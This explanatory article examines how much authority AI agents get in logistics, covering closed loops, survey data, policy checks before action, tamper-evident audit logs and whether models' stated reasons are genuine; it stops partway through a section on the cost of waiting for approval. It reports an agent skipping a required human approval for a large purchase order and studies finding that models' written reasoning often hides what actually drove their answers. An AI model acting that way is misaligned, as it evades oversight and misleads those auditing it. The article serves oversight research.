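# Should AI agents be given authority to act in the physical world? Closed loops in logistics, and the sequence from event to decision to audit

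## What is a closed loop in logistics, and how much may AI agents do in it today?

Logistics is storing goods and moving them to where they are wanted. It covers freight by road, rail, sea and air, and the warehouses in between. For decades, companies have used software to count stock, book lorries and warn when a delivery will be late or a shelf will soon be empty. The software usually stops at the warning, and a planner decides what to do and makes the phone call or types in the order.

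In logistics, a closed loop is an arrangement in which a system senses, predicts, decides and acts, then senses the result, without needing a person between the steps. The term comes from control engineering. (A "closed-loop supply chain" is a separate concept, the return and reuse of products.) An advisory system, by contrast, recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out.

Interest in closing the loop has grown with AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a model, usually a language model like those behind chatbots, to choose its next actions towards a goal and carry them out through tools such as a stock database or a booking system. Warehouse operators and freight companies now have to decide how much these agents may do on their own.

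### How the loop runs

In an invented but ordinary case, shops have ordered 20 pallets of bottled water for tomorrow morning. A regional warehouse has 8 in stock, and a lorry with the other 12 is due at two in the afternoon. The vehicles to the shops leave at six.

The loop starts with current data. The lorry's tracker sends its position, the warehouse's records show 8 pallets in stock, and the order book shows orders for 20. A forecasting model combines the position with traffic and past journeys and predicts that the lorry will arrive at seven in the evening, an hour after the vehicles leave for the shops, so the shops will be 12 pallets short. The warehouse could hold the vehicles back, fetch 12 pallets from a sister warehouse, or send 8 now and the rest a day later. Each option uses more fuel, requires overtime or annoys customers, and the system picks one.

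Suppose it picks the sister warehouse. It then has to create a transfer order, book a vehicle and assign a person or machine to load it. When the vehicle arrives, scanners at the dock count the pallets as they come off. If they count 10, the shortage is 2, and the loop starts again with that shortage.

The loop is called closed because it returns to sensing. Software that sent the transfer order but never checked the dock would be running what engineers call "open loop", and someone at a shop would discover that two pallets were missing. An advisory system does the same sensing and predicting, then shows the options on a screen and waits for a person to decide.

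Several layers of software, together called execution systems, turn a decision into work, such as moving a pallet. Each layer has its own amount of time to react.

| Level | What it settles | Rough time to react |
|---|---|---|
| Transport management | Which loads travel together, with which carrier, by which route | Hours to days for a plan, minutes for a diversion |
| Warehouse management | Where stock sits, which orders go out and in what sequence | Minutes to hours |
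| Warehouse execution and control | Which robot, conveyor lane or worker takes the next task | Seconds to minutes |
| Machine control | Motor speed, braking, the height of a fork or lift | Milliseconds |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and suppliers draw the borders between levels differently. The figures still limit the levels at which an agent can work. An agent built on a large language model usually takes a few seconds to make a decision, and longer if it looks things up. That is fast enough to rebook a lorry but far too slow to stop a forklift before it hits a person. So dedicated controllers generally run the bottom level, and any agent sets the tasks they carry out.

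### Rules, optimisers, controllers and agents

Warehouses used automatic decision-making long before AI agents were available. Vendors now market much of that older technology as "agentic", so it helps to know what it does.

The simplest closed loop uses a fixed rule. Many stock systems reorder a product when the quantity on the shelf falls to a set point. A planner calculates this point by multiplying daily demand by the supplier's delivery time in days, then adding a reserve. If shops take 40 cases a day, the supplier needs 3 days and the reserve is 50 cases, the system reorders when stock falls to 40 × 3 + 50 = 170 cases. It follows this rule even in the week before the product is discontinued.

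An optimiser searches possible plans for the one that minimises a quantity someone has specified, usually cost, while meeting constraints such as "fill every order" and "overload no vehicle". In March 2026, the Center for Transportation & Logistics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced an optimiser called GENESIS, which its Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab had built with the Spanish company Mecalux (MIT CTL, 2026). GENESIS uses a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate plans, keeps and recombines the better ones, and repeats. It works through thousands of scenarios to find how much stock each warehouse in a network should hold and when to replenish it. Although the computation is hard, GENESIS has no authority to act on its recommendations, and people still place the orders.

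A machine controller is the reverse case, with very simple reasoning and complete freedom to act. If a conveyor belt should run at 1.0 metres a second and the sensor reads 0.9, the controller raises the motor's power in proportion to the shortfall, reads again a few milliseconds later, and corrects again. Nobody could approve corrections at that speed, and nobody needs to, because the controller has only one quantity to hold steady and an engineer has tested the range of things it can do.

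An AI agent has no such short list. A planner gives it a goal in words, say "keep tomorrow's shop deliveries complete", and the model chooses what to look up, which tools to use and in what order. It might run an optimiser, apply the reorder rule, or write to a haulier. Muratorplus' *AI samo zamawia towar, kieruje robotami i wybiera promocje?*, a Polish trade article on retail and logistics, defines agents in much the same way, as systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks within set rules, using outside tools. In IT-Online's *AI-driven, hyperconnected tech reshapes supply chains* (2026), the research firm Gartner similarly describes agentic AI as agents that go beyond insights to execution.

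Conveyor motors have run in closed loops for generations. The new proposal is to use closed loops for higher-level decisions in transport planning and warehouse management, where the choices vary enough that companies have kept people to make them.

### How a decision reaches the goods

An agent cannot lift anything itself. Its decisions can reach the physical world in three ways, which differ greatly in how much human judgement comes between decision and action.

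An AI agent can give instructions to people. Muratorplus describes cameras that watch shop shelves and an agent that turns the gaps they detect into refilling tasks for the staff. Warehouse workers receive similar instructions through a headset or a handheld screen. By the strict definition this loop is still open, because a person has to carry the box, but that person is there only to do the physical work. A picker sent to aisle 14 usually can't tell why, so the walk there hardly counts as a human check on the decision. The picker can still notice physical problems, such as a flooded aisle.

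An agent can also send orders to an execution system. It posts a transfer in the warehouse management system or a booking in the transport system, and the software below turns that into tasks as if a planner had typed it. Muratorplus gives the example of mobile robots, which agents work with through the warehouse execution layer. When a robot meets an obstacle or priorities change, the system recalculates the fleet's routes in near real time. Sending orders this way lets an agent direct many machines with little engineering, since one valid entry in the right database can set twenty of them moving. The execution system will reject an order for stock that does not exist, but it has no basis for rejecting a valid order that is unwise.

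Direct command of machines, where the model steers the arm or the vehicle, is the rarest of the three. The industry calls this physical AI. According to IT-Online, Gartner describes it as AI models combined with sensors, robotics and automation systems to sense, analyse and act in real time. Interempresas' *Agilox da un paso más en la implantación de la IA física*, a Spanish article on a maker of mobile robots, states that industrial robotics does not yet use physical AI widely, and that the main difficulties are integrating the intelligence into the machine and having the machine interact with its surroundings. Driverless trucks also belong in this category and have a long record of testing.

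In most cases that companies now describe as agents acting in the physical world, the agent therefore writes to a database or sends a message, and older, better-tested systems connect it to equipment such as forklifts.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's authority is the set of actions the company allows it to carry out without asking. This is separate from its ability, which depends on the model and its tools. The agent in the bottled-water case might be able to arrange the transfer, with a good forecast and a login to both warehouses, and still have to ask first.

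The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, builds on that separation. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement, and treats the level as a choice developers can make without changing the model, tools or setting. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which an agent's tools can expand or restrict. In its example, an agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. A warehouse can limit an agent's agency by withholding the login to the booking system, or limit its autonomy by providing the login but requiring a person to sign off on bookings.

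The essay then sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. Its running example is an agent that helps write a research report, but the roles carry over fairly easily to the missing water.

- With the planner as *operator*, the planner drives and the agent helps on request, for instance by listing which warehouses have water.
- With the planner as *collaborator*, the two divide the work, and the planner can take over any part of it at any time.
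- With the planner as *consultant*, the agent draws up and runs the plan, and asks for preferences along the way: would the shops rather have a late delivery or a short one?
- With the planner as *approver*, the agent comes back only when it is stuck, lacks a password, or has reached an action that it must not take without a signature.
- With the planner as *observer*, the agent settles everything. The planner can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

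Industry usage is coarser, and three terms are enough for most purposes. Approval, or "human in the loop", means a person must agree before the action happens. Supervision, or "human on the loop", means the agent acts within limits while a person watches and can step in. Full autonomy means the agent acts without anyone having to watch.

The two vocabularies only partly match. Full autonomy corresponds to the essay's observer level, but approval appears throughout its scale. Even the lowest-level agent waits for approval when it proposes an action unprompted, while the agent with an "approver" takes most steps without asking and stops only at those marked as consequential. A company that advertises human approval could mean either. Supervision has no matching level. A shift manager who can cancel one transfer and let the rest run has more control than the essay's observer, who can only switch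 everything off, but the agent does not wait for that manager as it would for an approver.

Giving a whole agent one level is also a problem because the same software may move stock without approval, need approval before promising a delivery date, and have no access to payments. For logistics it makes more sense to assign a level to each action, as the available figures on current practice do.

### What companies let agents do

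Those figures come from a survey by the MIT lab and Mecalux, published in November 2026 as *The state of generative and agentic AI in warehouse operations*. Nearly 2,000 experienced supply chain and warehouse professionals in 21 countries answered it, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational* (2026). They described particular uses of agents, and the survey team counted what the agents in them decide without human approval:

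| Kind of decision | Share of agentic uses in which agents make it without approval |
|---|---|
| Inventory movements | 51% |
| Data corrections | 42% |
| Commitments to customers | 22% |
| Financial decisions | 12% |

The most common form of oversight was supervision, with employees who monitor and can step in.

The 51% is a share of uses, not of all stock movements or all warehouses. "Inventory movement" is also a broad term, covering anything from reassigning a pallet in the records to sending a vehicle to fetch it. Even so, companies most readily hand over the decisions closest to the physical world, and are far more reluctant to hand over those about money and promises. A likely reason is that a pallet in the wrong aisle takes a few minutes to put back, whereas a payment or a promised date involves an outsider who may hold the company to it. This is already a crude version of graduated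 authority, in which an agent's freedom to act depends on how much harm an action could do. However, it considers only goods and leaves out the risk to people on the warehouse floor.

Respondents reported high adoption. 56% of organisations had agentic AI at large-scale deployment or full integration, and 61% had reached that stage with generative AI, the broader family of systems that produce text and other content. But about three in four applications had been at their current stage for less than a year. Respondents saw at least moderate improvement in 81% of agentic uses and 87% of generative ones, but significant gains that had been measured and documented in only 36% and 39%. Part of the gap reflects gains that were real but moderate. Where respondents could quantify the gain, it was typically around 20% on the measure they cared about most.

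Governance, meaning a company's rules for its AI and their enforcement, was also associated with better reported results. Among businesses with comprehensive and actively enforced governance, 46% reported significant, documented improvements from agentic AI, against 23% in the comparison group. For generative AI, the figures were 51% and 26%. The differences remained after controlling for deployment status, region, industry and budget. MHL News repeats the report's warning that this association does not prove cause. One reason for caution is that the measure counts only documented improvements. A company that enforces rules about its AI presumably also keeps better records, so it would score higher even if its agents worked no better than anyone else's. The four controls do not account for this difference in record-keeping.

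All of these answers are self-reported, and one of the two publishers, Mecalux, sells warehouse automation and software. MIT CTL's *Intelligent Logistics Systems Lab* describes the lab's partnership with Mecalux as a cornerstone and acknowledges the company's support. In December 2026 Mecalux opened a technology centre in Gijón, where one of the first projects is a new generation of AI agents for warehouse managers, according to Europa Press' *Mecalux inaugura en Gijón un nuevo centro tecnológico de IA y software*. Mecalux's commercial interest is a reason for caution about the adoption figures and the optimistic forecasts. It is less of a reason to doubt the finding that only about a third of agentic uses have a significant, documented gain, because that result is unfavourable to a company selling such systems. In the invitation to its *Roundtable* on warehouse AI, held in November 2026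 as the survey came out, MIT CTL wrote that industry claims "are running ahead of the evidence". The agenda included post-mortems of abandoned projects and rules for how far agents may act alone.

In the survey, 57% of organisations expect that by 2028 AI will "make or execute" more than 25% of the operational decisions in their warehouses on its own, as do 70% of the companies that have fully integrated the technology. This forecast will be hard to check. "Make or execute" includes carrying out a planner's decision, which takes no authority from the planner. The share also depends on what counts as a decision. If every choice of storage bin counts, ordinary warehouse software passed 25% long ago, but if only the choices that planners now make count, 25% would be a very large transfer of authority in about two years. It is safest to read the forecast as a sign of intent. Investment plans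 are consistent with that, as 90% expect to raise their AI investment over the next two to three years (up from 87% in the previous year's survey), and 29% expect to raise it by more than a quarter.

Forty per cent of companies named integration with old systems as the top constraint on expanding generative AI, and 54% thought that better links to warehouse management and to ERP, the software that runs a company's purchasing and accounts, would speed adoption most. Agents face the same obstacle at the execute step of the loop, since an agent that cannot write to those systems can only advise. Fifty-six per cent of organisations said AI had mainly moved employees to higher-value tasks, while 11% reported fewer employees and 9% more. Seventy-three per cent were retraining people on the warehouse floor, and 61% were creating new technical roles. The report advises latecomers to set up governance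 before expanding, to treat data quality and integration as core work, and to review results over the first 12 to 24 months before deciding whether to continue.

### Forecasts and named companies

The logistics group DHL expects the same shift. It publishes a Logistics Trend Radar every two years, and the eighth edition, of September 2026, ranks agentic AI among the most significant emerging trends. According to Logistics Update Africa's *DHL identifies AI, workforce trends shaping logistics*, the Radar uses "AI Analytics" for systems that find patterns, forecast disruptions and recommend a response, and "Agentic AI" for systems that plan, decide and carry the response out. The examples are anticipating stock shortages, rerouting shipments around a disruption and adjusting transport capacity in real time. "The next chapter is about action," said Klaus Dohrmann, who heads trend research in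 DHL's innovation division, in MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously*. The same article reports that DHL thinks autonomous AI makes governance, security and human oversight more important, and that it expects humanoid robots to come later.

The Radar is an outlook that deals mostly with what "could" or "can" happen, so it is weak evidence of what agents are permitted to do this year. DHL's Chinese announcement, *AI迈向自主行动时代，物流行业仍以人为本* (roughly, "AI enters the age of autonomous action, and logistics stays centred on people"), gives its horizon as the next ten years and describes AI as an actor that works together with people.

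Transport Journal (2025) reported in November that DHL Supply Chain, the group's contract logistics division, was already using AI agents from the start-up HappyRobot in several regions, and was expanding their use to improve customer service and make jobs more attractive. The article says the agents' tasks include appointments and calls them autonomous, but that word doesn't specify how much authority they have. It could describe an agent that may only offer a haulier the free slots at a loading dock, or one that may also decide who waits by moving other hauliers' bookings to make room.

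The tools named at the American retailer Walmart seem closer to advising than acting. The trade magazine Muratorplus lists Wally, which helps the company's merchants analyse sales data, and Load Planner and Dispatcher, which help plan fleet routes around weather and traffic. On that description a person still decides the route, though the article is only a summary and Walmart may allow the tools more authority than it suggests. According to the same article, agents in retail place some stock orders automatically "in certain scenarios" but only suggest moving goods between sites, so a single agent can act on some tasks and advise on others. *Creating value from AI and digital capabilities in logistics operations*, by the management consultancy McKinsey, mentions track-and-trace agents already in use. Tracking by itself is the sensing part of the loop and requires hardly any authority. Mecalux's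 planned agents also count as advisers for now, since the company says they will help warehouse managers with strategic tasks and speed up their decisions.

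## How does the sequence from event to decision to audit work?

A company that lets an agent act without asking still wants to control each action before it happens and examine it afterwards. One design for this runs from an event to a decision to an audit. The phrase describes a way of building the system and does not appear to be the name of a published standard, so suppliers may divide the sequence differently. Written out in full, it has seven steps:

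1. *Validated event.* A sensor or business system reports a change, and software tests whether the report is believable.
2. *Context.* The agent looks up the facts that bear on the event, such as stock, positions and prices.
3. *Options.* The agent compares possible responses and chooses one.
4. *Policy check.* Software outside the agent tests whether the chosen action lies within the agent's authority.
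5. *Action.* An execution system turns the choice into work.
6. *Confirmation.* Sensors or people establish what physically happened.
7. *Audit.* Someone who did not make the decision compares the records with the rules and the results.

The phrase "event to decision to audit" leaves out the policy check, the action and the confirmation. Without a policy check, nobody asks whether the agent had permission until the audit, when the goods have already moved. Without a separate entry for the action, the records show what the agent chose but not what happened next, and a transport system can reject a booking or send it twice. Without confirmation, the company knows that it gave an order but not whether the order was carried out.

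### A trailer warms at night

In a hypothetical case, a refrigerated trailer is carrying 22 pallets of yoghurt to a depot, where staff will unload it by 05:30. The yoghurt must stay at or below 5 °C.

At 02:10 an air sensor near the trailer's rear door reads 7.1 °C. A single warm reading might mean only that somebody opened the door, so the software waits for two more readings, compares them with those from a sensor at the front, and checks the door switch. Both sensors are warm, the door is shut, and the refrigeration unit has sent a fault code. At 02:16 the software accepts the event and passes it to the agent.

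The agent then collects its context. Yoghurt warms more slowly than the air around it, and a forecasting model puts the load at 3.0 °C now, rising by 1.0 °C an hour while the unit is off. That leaves two hours, until 04:16. The agent finds three options:

| Option | Load back in the cold | Forecast temperature by then | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the depot | 05:30 | 6.2 °C | none |
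| Stop at a garage for repairs | 04:30 | 5.2 °C | €350 |
| Divert to a cold store 38 km away | 03:16 | 4.0 °C | €640 |

Only the cold store keeps the load under the limit, so the agent picks it. At 02:17 the policy software checks the plan against four rules. The agent may divert a chilled load if the store is on the company's approved list, the extra cost is below €1,000, the driver has enough legal driving time left, and the agent has not already sent two loads to that store tonight. The software takes these facts from the company's records, not from the agent's message. It finds one earlier diversion and allows the plan.

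At 02:18 the transport system sends the driver the new destination and books a dock. At 02:30 the tracker shows the trailer on the road to the cold store, which is the first evidence that anything physical has changed. If the driver had missed the message, the tracker would have shown the trailer still heading for the depot, and there would have been more than an hour and a half left to phone him. The trailer reaches the cold store at 02:54. Scanners count 22 pallets, the last one goes in at 03:16, and a probe thermometer reads 4.2 °C.

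The next day, a quality manager who had no part in the decision audits it. The load warmed by 1.2 °C in the hour instead of the forecast 1.0 °C. At that rate, a load starting from 3.0 °C has only 1 hour 40 minutes before it gets too warm, so the manager corrects the forecast for that type of trailer. Maintenance records show that a driver reported the faulty unit three days earlier and that a planner sent the trailer out anyway. Although the agent handled the night well, the audit still improved the next forecast and traced the breakdown to a person.

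### What the records contain

The system needs a record of the event and a record of the decision. For the trailer, they might hold the following:

| Record | Field | Entry for the trailer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Identifier | E-301 |
| Event | Source | Air sensors at rear and front, trailer 17 |
| Event | Time measured and time accepted | 02:10 to 02:16, accepted 02:16 |
| Event | Readings | Rear 7.1, 7.5, 7.9 °C; front 6.6, 7.0, 7.4 °C |
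| Event | Validation | Sensors agree, door shut, fault code present |
| Decision | Identifier and the event it answers | D-118, answering E-301 |
| Decision | Agent and model version | Cold-chain agent, version 4.2 |
| Decision | Facts retrieved, with source and time | Load forecast, free space at the store, driver's hours, all at 02:16 |
| Decision | Options compared | Depot, garage, cold store, with forecasts and costs |
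| Decision | Choice and stated reason | Cold store, the only option below 5 °C |
| Decision | Authority | Diversion rules, version 9, approved by the transport manager |
| Decision | Result of the policy check | Allowed, 02:17 |
| Both | Link to the previous entry | A code computed from that entry |

The action and its confirmed result go into later entries that point back to D-118, because nobody should be able to reopen a decision record and add to it.

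Version numbers matter because an auditor who applied today's list of approved stores to last month's diversion could find a fault where there was none. Sure (2026), in *AGL-1*, a proposed model for governing AI inside companies, calls for similar detail whenever an agent looks something up: the query, who made it, whether they had access, and which sources came back, in which versions. In Sure's example, a customer-support agent retrieves an outdated policy and follows it correctly, and a log without versions would not show what went wrong. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no tests of it.

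Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, list 18 fields for every event. Most concern authority and integrity, for example the contract under which the agent acts, the person or body it acts for, the permission it used and the data it received. The effects they consider are changes to stored data and calls to outside services. None of the fields holds a physical measurement, so a logistics company would have to add fields for the thermometer reading and the pallet count.

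### The check before the action

An ordinary access right covers one kind of action at a time. It can allow or forbid an agent to divert trailers, but it can't express the rule about a third load for the same store, which depends on what happened earlier in the night. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes policies that take account of an agent's path, meaning the series of steps it has taken so far. In one example, an agent reads confidential data and then sends an email outside the company, and either step would be harmless alone.

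In this scheme a policy is a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, its path, the proposed next action, and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. It returns a number π between 0 and 1, the probability that the action breaks the rule. The numbers from all the policies combine into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If two policies return 0.1 and 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on the score, the software allows the action, pauses it (for instance to ask a person) or blocks it.

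The formula gives a true probability only if breaches of different rules are independent, and the score rises as a company adds rules. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that this could block actions that no single policy would block, and that current systems often use scores as severity ratings without calibrating them against real violations. Six of their eight sample policies return yes or no, as the trailer rules do, which avoids the problem. Kaptein and colleagues also require every policy to return the same answer to the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the check.

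The paper contains no experiments, and the working system it describes is a product of Kyvvu, a company to which at least two of the three authors belong. Kaptein and colleagues propose that, where regulation requires guarantees, the system should block every action if the checking software fails. Blocking is a safe default for an email, but it would leave the yoghurt in the trailer warming on the motorway, so a physical system also needs a fallback such as an alarm to the night planner.

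The policy software must also decide how far to trust the agent's own account of its plan. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), that account can never widen the agent's authority. The agent fills in a form with its purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the risk and the evidence, and a server compares the entries with facts it holds itself. For amounts, the actual request must not exceed the declared amount, and the declared amount must not exceed the authorised one. If an agent with authority for €1,000 declares a diversion costing up to €700 and books one for €640, the claim passes. A contradiction leads to refusal, and uncertainty leads to human review.

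Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the software gave the specified result in all of them. It let through none of the 96 that contained a flat contradiction. This shows only that the program follows its specification. In an exploratory run with hosted language models, they report agreement in only 156 of 224 attempts, and in 152 after rechecking the saved claims with newer software. Real models may often fill in such forms badly.

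In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) put the check inside the agent instead. Before each action, software adds the company's rules to the model's instructions, and the model reasons about whether to proceed, correct itself or refer the matter to a person. They tried this on Flowr, a system whose four agents forecast demand, place orders, deal with suppliers and replenish stock for supermarkets. They ran four scenarios ten times each with varied wording. The agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and the reasoning added about 0.65 seconds per action.

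One of the two errors involved a $45,000 purchase order. The rules required a person's approval above $10,000, but in one of ten runs the agent did not ask for it. Bandara and colleagues report that in both failed runs the agent found the right rules and noticed the conflict, but still reached the wrong conclusion. Its written reasoning was complete in all 40 runs, including these two, so a complete record does not show that a decision was correct. They also report 100% precision in escalation, but that figure covers only the 19 escalations the agent made, not the twentieth it should have made.

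A line of ordinary code that compares 45,000 with 10,000 would not make this mistake, so the experiment by Bandara and colleagues better supports keeping the policy check outside the agent than inside it. They conclude that rules inside the agent's reasoning work better than outside enforcement, but they did not test outside enforcement, and they advise adding it where a company needs certainty.

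### Making the records hard to alter

Auditors need to know that nobody has rewritten the records. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from data. In practice, any change to the data changes the code. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it.

Suppose the event record E-301 has the hash 9f3c (real hashes are much longer) and the decision record D-118 stores that hash. If someone later changes the recorded temperature from 7.1 °C to 4.1 °C, the hash of E-301 becomes, say, 27b0, which doesn't match the 9f3c in D-118. To hide the change, they have to alter D-118 too. That changes D-118's hash, so they have to alter the next record as well, and so on to the end of the log.

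A forger who controls the whole log can rewrite entries or cut off the newest ones and still leave a chain of hashes that looks valid. A separate recorder that signs every entry guards against rewriting, because the forger can't produce its signatures. It doesn't expose a cut at the end, since the remaining entries still carry valid signatures. To detect such a cut, a company can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as a customer or insurer, which shows how far the log extended at that point. Entries written since the last deposit can still disappear unnoticed.

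Rhodes and Kang use a signing recorder and add a condition, which is that nothing may happen before the recorder has sealed an entry for it. Only one component holds the passwords needed to act, and it must obtain the recorder's receipt first. Afterwards a validator tests whether:

- a valid contract authorised the run;
- a gateway, the software through which all actions must pass, approved each action;
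- nothing took effect after a refusal;
- the chain of hashes is intact;
- the stored inputs match the ones declared in the record, so that someone can replay the run.

On a single computer, the prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, and a typical record of eight events compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes. Rhodes and Kang then attacked the prototype with actions that bypassed the gateway and with altered records, in 10,000 trials each. The validator rejected every attack and accepted every genuine record. They point out that its design guaranteed this result. They did not try forged signatures, and the tests involved no physical goods. Both work for the company AlphaBitCore.

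Their security proof helps to show what such a log can't guarantee. It puts an upper limit on the chance that an attacker gets a false record past the validator:

chance of breaking the cryptography + ε(unrecorded action) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock failure)

The cryptographic part is negligible. The other three depend on how well the company runs its systems. In logistics, the chance of an unrecorded action is probably large, because a driver can leave the motorway or a worker can move a pallet by hand without a password.

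An intact chain also does not show that the entries were true when the system wrote them. If a torn door seal lets warm air blow over both of the trailer's sensors, the log preserves two misleading readings. The probe thermometer at the cold store is useful here because it is a separate instrument and measures the yoghurt itself. A valid record does not mean that the action was wise, either. Rhodes and Kang note that if a contract permits harmful actions, their system will certify those actions as valid.

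### Are a model's stated reasons the real ones?

In the decision record for the trailer, the model's stated reason is that the cold store was the only option below 5 °C. The log can prove that the model wrote this at 02:17, but not that it made the choice for that reason.

Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how accurately the working of 12 openly available models reflects what influenced their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favoured it or that the model itself had chosen it before. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, used as a judge, classified the working as mentioning the hint's influence in 69.7% of those cases.

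The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was only 35.5% for hints about the model's own earlier answer. A second way of scoring the same cases gave 82.6% overall, so the rate depends on the scoring method. It also depends on the hints. An earlier experiment, which Young set out to extend, used less explicit hints and found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both models from early 2025.

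Decision records may well keep only a short final explanation, where models mention hints much less often. In a rough keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Exam questions are very different from freight decisions, but a freight agent could easily come across a similar hint, such as an old note that a load "went to store B last time". It might follow the note but give the temperature as its reason.

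The problem also appears when nobody plants a hint. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a model answered no when asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and no again to the opposite question. It reasoned about hemispheres the first time, then argued the second time that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

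Another way to test the link is to plant an error in the reasoning and see whether the rest follows it, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of an agent's reasoning and reported that the final answer stayed the same in about 77% of 30 cases. This is weak evidence, because the description of the experiment mentions 500 questions, and the rates given for separate subjects (92%, 96% and 20%) can't all come from 30 cases. The test would also count an agent as unfaithful if it spotted the planted error and corrected it.

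*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compares a driving model on 200 scenes before and after further training to improve its driving. After the training, the model often planned a better path even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. The paper mentions a single annotator, and Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive, so the written reasoning may still influence the driving. They also argue more generally that reasoning can match the scene and the action at every step and still be a rationalisation, written alongside the computation that chose the action.

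They suggest changing the facts as a better test. If a driving model gives a fallen tree as its reason for changing lane, a tester can remove the tree from the picture and see whether the model still changes lane. An auditor could do the same with the trailer by loading the stored inputs, doubling the distance to the cold store, running the same model several times, and checking whether the choice changes. This is possible only if the company has kept the inputs and the model version.

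Auditors can also examine the agent's actions instead of its stated reasons. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) describes a method that checks, for each requirement of a task, what the agent's next action implies against the evidence in the log. When the agent books a dock, it acts as if it knows whether the store has free space. If the log contains no reply from the store before the booking, the agent was guessing, whatever reason it gave.

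Unreliable reasons from a model interfere more with an audit's use in improving the next decision than with its use in assigning responsibility. To assign responsibility, an auditor mainly needs to know which facts were available, which rule allowed the action and who approved that rule, and none of this depends on the model's account. Improving the next decision requires knowing the actual cause, and a plausible but false reason can lead the company to fix the wrong thing.

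### Event sourcing, autonomic computing and flight recorders

Much of this design is old. In event sourcing, a common way to build business software, a program stores every change as a new event instead of overwriting old data. If a warehouse starts with 8 pallets, receives 12 and sends out 20, the entries add up to a current stock of zero. Programmers can replay the events to rebuild the database as it was at any past moment, and they correct a mistake by adding an opposite entry. Correcting a mistake with goods also takes physical work, such as moving a pallet back with a forklift, and is sometimes impossible, since cooling spoiled yoghurt doesn't make it fresh again. Event sourcing also doesn't normally record the rejected options or the authority behind the choice.

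IBM's work on autonomic computing in the early 2000s aimed at computer systems that manage themselves. It described a loop in which a managing program monitors, analyses, plans and executes, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The loop runs from the event to the action, and the next round of monitoring confirms the action. In the loop's basic form, though, the same program plans and executes, guided by policies in its own store, and no independent person examines the results.

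Flight recorders supply only that missing part and do not help fly the aircraft. They store measurements from the aircraft and sound from the cockpit in a case built to survive a crash. Investigators can then compare what the crew said with what the controls did, much as an auditor should compare an agent's reasons with its commands. Their findings make later flights safer but come too late to prevent the crash being investigated.

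### What an audit can repair

An audit can assign responsibility and improve the next decision, but neither the audit nor any earlier step in the sequence can undo a physical act.

Reversible actions are only a partial exception. A worker can put a pallet back in the right aisle, but the repair is a second act with its own cost, and it works only if someone finds the mistake before the pallet leaves for a shop. Audits of human decisions come just as late, so their timing is no reason to prefer people to agents. If a night planner had sent the trailer to the wrong place, the quality manager could not have saved the yoghurt either. Because audits come late, a physical system needs checks that work before the goods are lost. The policy check at 02:17 could have stopped a bad diversion, and the tracker at 02:30 could have exposed a failed one while the load was still cold.

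A stronger reply is that frequent audits of small actions limit the total harm, even though they don't undo any of it. Suppose an agent reassigns 60 pallets an hour, and a faulty rule sends them all to the wrong aisle, where each takes a worker five minutes to put back. If the company audits once a week, it finds 10,080 misplaced pallets, or 840 hours of work. If it audits every hour, it finds 60 pallets, or 5 hours of work.

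This reply is right for much warehouse work, provided that each mistake is small, easy to reverse and visible in the records, and that someone can stop the agent as soon as an audit finds a problem. Small actions can also cause harm in combination. Forty pallets may each stand in a permitted place and together block a fire exit, and auditing one move at a time would miss the problem. Frequent audits also cannot prevent a single act that does all its damage at once, such as sending a forklift into an aisle where someone is working.

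Fast audits are also less independent. Few companies would pay people to examine 60 pallet moves an hour through the night, so a program will usually do the hourly audit by comparing forecasts with confirmed results. That program probably reads the same sensors as the agent and will repeat their errors. The company therefore still needs slow audits, in which a person checks the sensors against a separate thermometer.

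## What speaks for letting agents act without approval?

A cautious company might ask a person to approve every action beforehand, because an audit comes too late to save the goods. There are four arguments against this: waiting costs money, there are more decisions than people can review, people who overrule algorithms often make the result worse, and machines can take over dangerous or unwanted work. Companies that sell automation are prominent among those making these arguments. The evidence on overruling is more independent because much of it comes from university researchers, although retailers supplied the data and employ some of the authors.

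### The cost of waiting

Suppose a jam stops a sorting line that handles 3,000 parcels an hour. An agent works out within seconds that a second line has room for them, but it needs a supervisor's approval to divert them, and the supervisor is busy at the other end of the building. After 20 minutes, 1,000 parcels are waiting. If 30% of them miss the evening lorries, and each late parcel costs the company $4 in refunds and handling, the wait has cost $1,200:

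3,000 parcels an hour × ⅓ hour × 30% × $4 = $1,200

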